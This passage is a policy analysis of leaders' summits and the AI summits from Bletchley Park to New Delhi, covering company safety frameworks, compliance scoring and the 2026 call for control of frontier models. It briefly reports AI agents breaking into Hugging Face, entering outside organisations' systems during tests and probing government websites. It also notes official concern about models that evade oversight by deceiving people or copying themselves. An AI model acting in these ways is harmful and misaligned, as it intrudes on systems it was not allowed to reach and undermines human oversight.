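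This lesson is partly true. Vegard Tørstad, a researcher at Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, makes the strongest case that procedure decided the outcome. In *How France Delivered COP21*, Tørstad (2026) argues that Copenhagen failed because its Danish hosts let about 28 countries write the final text and gave the others an hour to consider it. In Paris, the French held short meetings with every delegation, mainly to listen, and circulated new drafts that reflected what they had heard. Tørstad cites an analysis of government statements in which criticism of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered praise by nearly four to one. That shows how angry governments were, but those that disliked the deal also had good reason to attack the way others made it.

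Dan Bodansky, an American professor of climate law who attended the Paris conference, thinks people overstate the French achievement. Bodansky (2015), in *Reflections on the Paris Conference*, points out that the last night in Paris was in some ways less transparent than Copenhagen. The hosts consulted countries one by one, and most delegations first saw some of the new wording hours before the end. They accepted it anyway. He gives three better reasons for the success:

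- Countries already knew the basic design, because it came from the Copenhagen Accord and they had adopted most of it in Cancún in 2010.
- China, Brazil and other large developing countries had changed their positions, and a joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 had made the change public.
- People expected less. Before Copenhagen many had hoped for a binding treaty that insiders knew was out of reach.

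Governments had also done much of their work before Paris. By 28 November 2015, 183 parties had submitted national emissions plans, according to the Global Governance Program (2015). The leaders who came for the opening therefore had little left to settle themselves, whereas those at Copenhagen had to settle almost everything at once.

In Bodansky's account, the Paris Agreement took its main ideas from the Copenhagen Accord, including national pledges, a limit of 2°C on warming, regular reporting and a pledge to raise climate finance from public and private sources. The leaders at Copenhagen had agreed in a few days on issues their negotiators had failed to settle in two years. But many countries refused to accept how they did it, and officials spent the next six years turning the Accord into a treaty. Leaders can break a deadlock, and it helps if they do so early enough for other countries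 to read the agreement.

The Paris Agreement also succeeded mainly in getting countries to agree. The national plans covered about 95% of the world's emissions but would have allowed roughly 3°C of warming. Each country chose its own target, which the agreement did not oblige it to meet. American negotiators insisted on replacing one "shall" with "should" so that Obama could join without a vote in Congress. Joining this way also made it easy to leave, and Donald Trump has since taken the United States out twice.

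### Scoring the promises of the G7

Some summits produce hundreds of promises, and researchers have tried to score how well governments keep them. In the early 1990s, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic promises of the first fifteen G7 summits, held from 1975 to 1989. Roughly, they divided the change a government achieved by the change it had promised. If it promised to cut inflation by four percentage points and inflation fell by two, it scored 0.5. A score of 1 meant that the government had done everything it promised, 0 meant no progress, and a negative score meant that things had moved the wrong way, with −1 the lowest possible.

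The average was 0.317, so leaders had delivered about a third of what they promised. Canada and Britain did well, while France and the United States did badly. Leaders kept their promises on trade and energy better than those on interest rates and exchange rates, which is not very surprising, since markets and central banks also influence those rates.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto now publishes the best-known scores, and its sister group scores the G20 in much the same way. The Toronto group also uses a scale from −1 to +1, but it scores what governments do rather than what happens to the economy. A member gets +1 for fully or almost fully carrying out a promise, 0 for partial work, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The researchers average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%. Suppose five of the eight members,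 counting the European Union, keep a promise, two partly keep it and one ignores it. The average is (5 − 1) ÷ 8, or +0.5, which is reported as 75%.

The conversion can mislead people. Governments that only partly kept each of their promises would score 50%, and von Furstenberg and Daniels' average of 0.317 converts to about 66%. Toronto's overall average is 78%, according to *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the Évian summit. Comparing that 78% with the earlier "third" greatly exaggerates how much leaders have improved. Even 66% and 78% are not properly comparable, because the two studies measured different things.

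Even so, the scores have probably risen. John Kirton, who founded the Toronto group, found that compliance grew over 31 years, including in the United States, and called this a "great puzzle" that scholars had not convincingly explained. Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis* reports 92% compliance for the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy. The 2025 summit at Kananaskis, in Alberta, was at 75% after about six months, well below Apulia at the same stage and below the 90% for Hiroshima in 2023.

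These studies are painstaking. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) takes 816 pages to assess 20 promises. But leaders made 148 promises at Kananaskis, and the G7 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* also assesses only 20, which the researchers considered priorities. Governments probably neglect obscure promises more than prominent ones, in which case the average score overstates how well they comply. The scoring also stops before the next summit. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers less than twelve months, which is too short to pass many laws or to show whether a government abandons a programme in its second year.

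A more serious difficulty is that leaders often promise what they already intend to do. If a finance ministry has already set aside £1 billion for clean energy and officials put that sum in the summit's text, the researchers will award the government +1 for spending it, even though the summit changed nothing. Another government might promise something it would never have considered otherwise, do half of it and score 0, although the summit made a real difference. Rising compliance could therefore mean either that leaders have become more reliable or that their sherpas have become better at choosing safe promises.

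Outside events also make it harder to tell what effect summits have. According to *G7 France*, all G7 members fully kept the promises on Ukraine that researchers assessed for 2014 and 2022, the years of the two Russian invasions. The score fell to 88% for 2015 and 56% for 2016, then rose to 94% for 2017. The researchers have assessed only 19 such promises since 1992, so one difficult promise can sharply lower a year's score. Still, the invasions seem more likely than the summits to have produced the perfect scores.

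Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement, so the summit would have no compliance score, yet it arguably changed more than most G7 summits. Judging a summit's effect requires knowing what governments planned beforehand and what they would have done without it. Archives can help, as they do for Reykjavik, but they usually open decades later. Budgets are quicker to check. If a promise was already in the previous year's budget, the summit deserves little credit for it. Comparing participants with countries that stayed away is also useful, although governments that attend a summit on uranium are probably the ones that already care about it.

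### When leaders' presence seems to matter, and whether AI is similar

Leaders seem to matter most when a negotiation needs a concession that only they can make. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections is the clearest case, and the bargain at Copenhagen is another. Some AI decisions are of this kind. For example, American and Chinese officials would need their presidents' approval before offering to let outsiders check how their countries' companies trained the most capable models.

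Reagan and Gorbachev's governments owned their missiles, so the two leaders could order soldiers to destroy them and let inspectors count what remained. Frontier AI models belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models shows that a leader has real power over a frontier AI company based at home, but most leaders have no such company. Verification would also be harder, because a model is much easier to copy than a missile.

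Private ownership doesn't rule out success. Some of the uranium that worried Obama sat in universities and civilian research centres, and governments could act because they licensed the reactors and often supplied the fuel. Climate change may be the closer comparison to frontier AI. Much of the world's pollution comes from businesses, and a leader who promises in Paris to cut it has to change taxes, subsidies or regulations at home. A promise about frontier AI likewise needs a law, or at least a credible threat of one, unless the companies already want to do what was promised.

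The nuclear summits did best with promises that one government could carry out alone and others could check. A country's pledge to remove its uranium by 2012, for example, is easy to judge. The equivalents for AI would be funding a testing institute, giving it a legal right to see models before release, or requiring companies to report serious incidents. A leader can promise any of these at a summit without waiting for China or the United States. Promises to slow down AI development are less suited to unilateral pledges, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

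The need for preparation carries over to AI almost completely, because it depends on how people negotiate and hardly at all on the technology. Paris worked partly because negotiators had worked from the same basic design for six years. Governments have no such design for frontier AI and have still not agreed on capability thresholds, so leaders who met tomorrow to negotiate a treaty would be in much the same position as those at Copenhagen. They could still do something useful by settling one or two political questions, such as whether inspectors may enter a company's data centres, and giving officials a year to work out the rest. But even a year is a long time in AI, and if negotiators took six, as they did between Copenhagen and Paris, their rules would probably cover models that nobody used any more.

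Repeated meetings also helped. Governments that had promised in 2010 to remove uranium knew that their leaders would meet again in 2012 and that other countries might ask about it. AI summits also recur, but each host picks new themes, so a government can hope that nobody at the next summit will ask about its old promises. Leaders could reduce this problem with little effort by opening each summit with a public report on what countries had promised at the last one. Hosts seldom suggest this, perhaps because leaders would have to accept some embarrassment.

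## What the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi agreed, and what was carried out

The first four AI summits took place in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi between November 2023 and February 2026. No American or Chinese president attended any of them in person. Governments endorsed a new text at each summit, and the later texts dealt less and less with frontier risk. Outsiders have closely checked one set of promises, which companies made at Seoul.

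### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Kamala Harris attended the Bletchley Park summit in Joe Biden's place, and Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 head of government there apart from the host, Rishi Sunak. Emmanuel Macron of France and Olaf Scholz of Germany sent representatives. Some of the main guests confirmed only very late, according to Matthew Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023).

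Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The signatories included China, the United States, Brazil, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, which could differ between countries. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the text and shows that New Zealand joined in October 2024. All the countries represented at the summit signed, which was easier because the text set no deadlines, although the countries looked forward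 to meeting again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China was not part of the group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangers to national security, safety and society both before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders did some of this testing, and planned to share the results where they safely could.

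Matthew Gill listed this among the summit's concrete results, describing it as an agreement that developers would submit models and governments would test them. That description is generous, because the companies recognised that testing mattered and that they shared responsibility for it, but the text did not oblige any of them to hand over a particular model by a particular date. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By 2026 the British and American institutes had better access, but it still depended on the companies' consent.

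The Bletchley Park summit also produced the British AI Safety Institute, plans for the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and a promise of further summits. Matthew Gill thought these results were at the upper end of what would have seemed plausible two weeks earlier, but he warned that technical and commercial forces were driving AI and that governments were still trying to catch up.

### Seoul, May 2024

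Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, hosted a video meeting of leaders on 21 May. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which set innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety. They also wanted their countries' AI rules to be compatible.

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says China refrained from signing, but China may have had less of a decision to make than that implies. The signatories listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) are the same ten countries, plus the EU, that made up the testing group at Bletchley Park six months earlier, and China was not in that group.

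The ministers' session the next day had wider participation. Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but China did not endorse the ministers' statement either. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed it. They recognised that a model able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself, could pose severe risks, and said they intended to help define the thresholds at which such risks become too great.

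Setting thresholds was the most specific task that governments had given themselves on frontier risk, and they did not finish it. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit set any. Governments made more progress on the plan to link national institutes, and the network was running within six months.

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted on the first day. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Tech Monitor (2024) reported that Bengio called the commitments an important step that would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

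### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was covered mainly under trust. Macron and Narendra Modi chaired the summit in person. J. D. Vance represented the United States, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China. Britain's new prime minister, Keir Starmer, sent his technology secretary in his place.

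The main text was a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website sets out three principles: science, solutions that focus on open models, and policy standards. The signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide and make AI serve the UN's development goals. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones about catastrophic risk.

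ThePrint, an Indian news site, first counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories. The number of countries later rose to 61, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

Vance's speech, which objected to heavy regulation, is the best guide to the American reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. These reasons are nearly opposite, since a text with more on security and governance might have satisfied Starmer but would have given Vance more to dislike.

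The new bodies reflected the new agenda. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, planned for that April, and France helped to start a coalition on sustainable AI. Both may be useful, since data centres use a lot of electricity, but neither tests models or deals with loss of control.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Modi hosted the AI Impact Summit. The leaders who attended included Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Guy Parmelin of Switzerland. The organisers divided the work into seven pillars, called chakras, including skills, science and energy efficiency.

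Governments had practically settled the declaration before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders gathered. The final version differs from it only in small spelling and grammar corrections and in the list of endorsers. Sherpas are supposed to settle most of a text in advance, but here they seem to have left the leaders nothing to negotiate. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration still came out a day late, on the Saturday evening. The organisers were probably waiting for signatures, since the wording had hardly changed.

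The first reports, such as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), said that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The official list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration.

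The words "risk", "safety" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. At Bletchley Park, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks, but in New Delhi they noted, in similar wording, that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The passage on secure and trusted AI also supports voluntary measures led by industry.

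The declaration lists voluntary projects rather than duties: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages. Governments only took note of most of these projects, so a country could ignore them all without breaking a promise. Fortune described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

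### Who signed what

| Text | Endorsers | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
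| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China have endorsed. At Bletchley, the two countries were able to agree publicly that catastrophe was possible when the declaration required little action from them. China did not endorse the two texts with the most practical content on frontier risk, one on testing and one on thresholds. The hosts in New Delhi brought everyone back by leaving frontier risk out of the declaration.

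### Which companies kept the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed in Seoul promised that by the Paris summit they would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Four more companies joined the original 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last recorded additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

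METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, analysed nine further frameworks in March 2025, bringing the total to twelve (METR, 2025). The number of companies with a framework had quadrupled in less than a year, which is good evidence that the deadline worked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same total for May, and it was still twelve at the end of the year, which suggests that the effect wore off quickly.

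That later count comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the French non-profit SaferAI. It lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral is based in Paris, which hosted the summit where the frameworks were due. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that eight of the twenty signatories had no framework, including all three Chinese ones. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR considers similar to safety frameworks but leaves out of its count of twelve. By these counts, between 60% and 70% of the signatories published something.

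xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and released its final version in August 2025. None of the late or silent companies paid a penalty, because nobody had the authority to impose one.

### The commitments clause by clause

AGORA's database of AI policies reproduces the commitments' eight numbered clauses in full in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In a preamble, the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues' findings cover most of the clauses, although they did not set out to audit them one by one.

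Under Clause I, companies promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release, and to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". Nine of the twelve frameworks cover between two and four kinds of danger, usually drawn from cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-copying models because it thought the research on them was immature. Most companies give no reason for what they leave out. Meta went furthest in working out how harm might happen. In one of its scenarios, a model carries out an entire break-in to a well-defended corporate network without human help. None of the twelve frameworks commits to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed.

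Under Clause II, each company was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with advice from trusted bodies such as its home government, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples. The signatories also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies' frameworks are weakest on this clause. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measure. A company can nearly always conclude that it has stayed below a limit defined this way.

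xAI's draft did contain specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and the final framework that came out the following month no longer included them. As the thresholds had only ever been in a draft, xAI could say that it had broken no rule. But the case shows how little a threshold is worth when the company that has to respect it can also delete it.

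Under Clause III, companies explain how they will reduce risks and keep them within their thresholds. This includes protecting the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Companies have more to offer here, because security controls and filters against misuse already exist. Their plans against loss of control are much less developed, and companies typically describe research they would like to do.

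Clause IV, on stopping, is the most demanding promise. Companies agreed to set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Most frameworks hedge this with phrases such as "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies also measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own policies.

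Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The Seoul text has no exception for companies in close competition. Anthropic could point to the preamble, which allows changes that a company explains, but a promise to stop loses most of its value if it lapses when stopping would mean losing ground to competitors. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model that had failed its safety tests is the best recent example of a company doing roughly what the clause describes.

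In **Clause V**, companies promised to keep investing to improve their ability to do all this. The clause specifies no amount, so it would be hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble's promise to give reasons publicly.

Under Clause VI, signatories were to assign responsibilities within the company and provide enough resources to carry them out. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and more than half the companies scored zero on this point. Seven of the twelve did not mention internal audit. These gaps are harder to excuse than the ones on thresholds, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and an AI company could create the same roles without new science.

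In **Clause VII**, companies promised to be publicly transparent about all of the above, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. They would still share those details with governments. The clearest breach alleged by Stelling and colleagues is that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

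Under **Clause VIII**, companies had to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public, so a company that involved none of them could comply by saying so. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, have gone further and promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale runs from 0% for a criterion the company never mentions, through 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one, up to 100%. The criteria fall into four groups, and the overall score is the average of the four group scores. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

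| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
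| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The criteria describe what a mature industry would do, which is more than the companies agreed to in Seoul, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. Anthropic's score of about a third is therefore not the share of its Seoul promises that it kept. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%. The median company scored 18%, so it could triple its score by adopting policies that competitors had already published.

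The scores also cover only what companies wrote, so a company can score well without keeping its promises, or badly because its framework is vague even though its engineers are careful. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were firmer. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six areas, also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. A government that wanted to know which company was safer would need to look at both promises and conduct. To judge conduct, it would need access that none of these assessors has.

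### Institutions built, or a subject spread thin

Defenders of the summits can point to several lasting results: testing institutes, a network that links them, a regular scientific report and a set of company policies that hardly existed before. They can also point to laws in California, which has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and New York, which passed a similar act in December 2025. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice under which they give such frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

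The idea has reached China as well. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They included Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. People who work on frontier risk in Beijing, Brussels and Sacramento now use the same few ideas, which makes an eventual agreement easier to write.

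The summits deserve a good share of the credit for spreading the idea of such frameworks, but less for inventing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul meeting, so lawmakers could have copied those. But a practice of three companies is easier to dismiss than a promise by twenty from several countries.

Turning the frameworks into law also exposes their main weakness. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will stop" takes a bigger legal risk than one that writes "we may consider stopping". The law may therefore reward vagueness unless it also specifies in some detail what a framework must contain. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* welcomes the frameworks as a first step but finds them insufficient, partly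 because they use different methods and categories and lack real external accountability.

The texts support critics who think that the series tried to cover too much. The New Delhi declaration had roughly three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley declaration and did not mention catastrophic risk, which had been central to the earlier text. Each host's choice of agenda and the change of American president in 2025 seem to have mattered more to this shift than the growth in numbers. A text for 87 countries has to suit all of them, but safety first shared the summit's title with innovation and inclusivity in Seoul, where only eleven participants agreed the leaders' text.

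Many governments would also reject the word "thin". New Delhi's agenda was closer than Bletchley Park's to the needs of a country that lacks electricity, skills and computing power. And leaders do not have to mention catastrophe in every declaration if testing and company policies address it elsewhere. That defence works for testing, which specialists have continued without much help from the later summits, but not for thresholds. Companies have mostly not set measurable ones, testing institutes have no mandate to decide what risk a society should accept, and the governments that took on the task in Seoul dropped it at the next two summits. The summits therefore achieved a good deal on frontier risk in the first seven months, but very little in the following twenty-one.

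### Proposals for reform and the plans for Geneva

Most proposals for improving on this record concern checks on the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues that outsiders should compare what a company did with what it promised, since it is often unclear whether companies follow their own policies. Such a review would have caught Grok 4's missing model card, but it would not help if a company fully complied with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues therefore look for more specific or binding commitments as well as independent oversight. They also point out that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens the company's commitments.

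Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said in July 2026 that Switzerland aimed to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV. That would address a fault in the summits, since every host so far has started again with a new name and a new list of themes. The government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One of the summit's two priorities includes safe use, so the word "safe" has returned after disappearing in New Delhi. However, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, does not single out frontier models.

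The Swiss have scheduled the summit back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event in Geneva that presents practical uses of AI. This saves delegates a journey and will bring in people who work in development and health, but it may also draw attention away from the few models that could do the most damage.

National leaders may not meet at the 2027 summit in Geneva. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported in August 2026 that there would be no meeting of heads of state and government, in order to limit costs. The government wanted concrete partnerships, projects and joint roadmaps instead. It also hoped private money would help fund the summit, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* adds that sponsors would not be allowed undue influence. If AI companies are among the sponsors, critics will want to know who enforces that rule.

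A summit of ministers and experts could still do the work that the last two left undone. It could publish a list of which signatories have a framework, or ask the testing institutes to draft a common threshold for one danger, such as cyber attacks. Ministers took up thresholds in Seoul, and leaders were not the reason they didn't finish. But a threshold that binds companies would cost some countries investment, and ministers would need their leaders' permission to accept that before they arrived in Geneva. The Swiss made their plan in August, a month before the call for control of frontier models. That call has given them reason to reconsider whom to invite.

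## Does leaders' attention last? The return to frontier risk in 2026

The AI summits are an imperfect measure of how much leaders care about frontier risk, because each host changes the themes and the guest list. The G7 is a more consistent one, because leaders of the same seven countries and the EU meet every year and have discussed AI at every summit since 2023. Their joint texts covered dangerous models most fully in late 2023 and barely mentioned them by mid-2025. Leaders returned to the subject in 2026, mostly outside the G7.

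### From Hiroshima to Évian

The May 2023 Hiroshima communiqué was milder than its reputation. In it, the leaders told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation, but nothing about weapons or loss of control.

Those talks, known as the Hiroshima process, produced the G7's strongest text on frontier risk. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should check whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack computer networks, and whether the model could copy itself.

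At Apulia in June 2024, the G7 leaders still wrote about managing AI's risks. They promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes and offices, and planned a label for companies that report on how they follow the Hiroshima code. They also asked for an action plan on AI at work. Pope Francis spoke to them about AI, which suggests that interest was still high, but they added little about catastrophic risk to what was already in the October 2023 code.

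In June 2025, at Kananaskis, the leaders issued a separate statement called "AI for Prosperity". It was mainly about getting small businesses and government departments to use AI, and the electricity this would take. They wanted the technology to be secure and trustworthy, but assigned no work on weapons or loss of control.

The AI summit in Paris had gone the same way four months earlier. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact and a role for the UN, according to *The Paris Summit*, by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wanted a deadline for binding international law and clear thresholds that would trigger audits. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, she warned governments not to wait for a calamity before acting, noting that seat belts became compulsory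 only after thousands of deaths. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* was a little more hopeful because, although politicians in the main hall lost interest, researchers at the side events had made progress.

Some of the same researchers tried again that September. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. Two former presidents, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, also signed. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no AI system should do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

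Before the Évian summit in June 2026, a Canadian official expected statements on particular issues but no full communiqué, according to Global News' *Canada and France to deepen intelligence exchanges, Carney says in Paris*. Peter Boehm, a senator who had prepared six G7 summits for Canadian prime ministers, attributed this largely to Donald Trump, since a text that everyone could sign would be too weak to be credible. A declaration launched by Emmanuel Macron that November suggests that Évian's contribution on AI was mostly a conversation. In listing the work its signatories were building on, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima "process" and the Seoul "commitments", but only a "meeting" at Évian.

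### The lunch and the summer that followed

The G7 leaders had their working lunch on 17 June with AI executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The guests agreed that something was needed, but the companies differed somewhat on what. Amodei had just called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Hassabis has put more weight on international standards, The National reports. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Paris Call, but Google had not.

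The lunch came before the incidents that alarmed many governments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Reports in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites added to the worry. The companies' warnings grew stronger too, and Amodei called that month for the industry to slow the pace of its most advanced work. By the time the General Assembly met, a leader who wanted to talk about loss of control could cite real incidents.

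### The September call and the Security Council

Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, for reasons they had already given in interviews. The text released by the President of the Republic of Finland makes three demands:

1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
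2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand, that companies adopt "mandatory" testing, is slightly confused. Testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it, and the signatories did not say who would. The third demand is more ambitious than anything in the four AI summit declarations, although agreeing to "explore" an institution would not commit anyone to setting it up.

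News reports gave different numbers of supporters. The original text had 22 signatories representing 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives the number as 20. The text stayed open for others to endorse. The 31 countries that took part in a later online meeting are a separate count, because a government can attend without signing.

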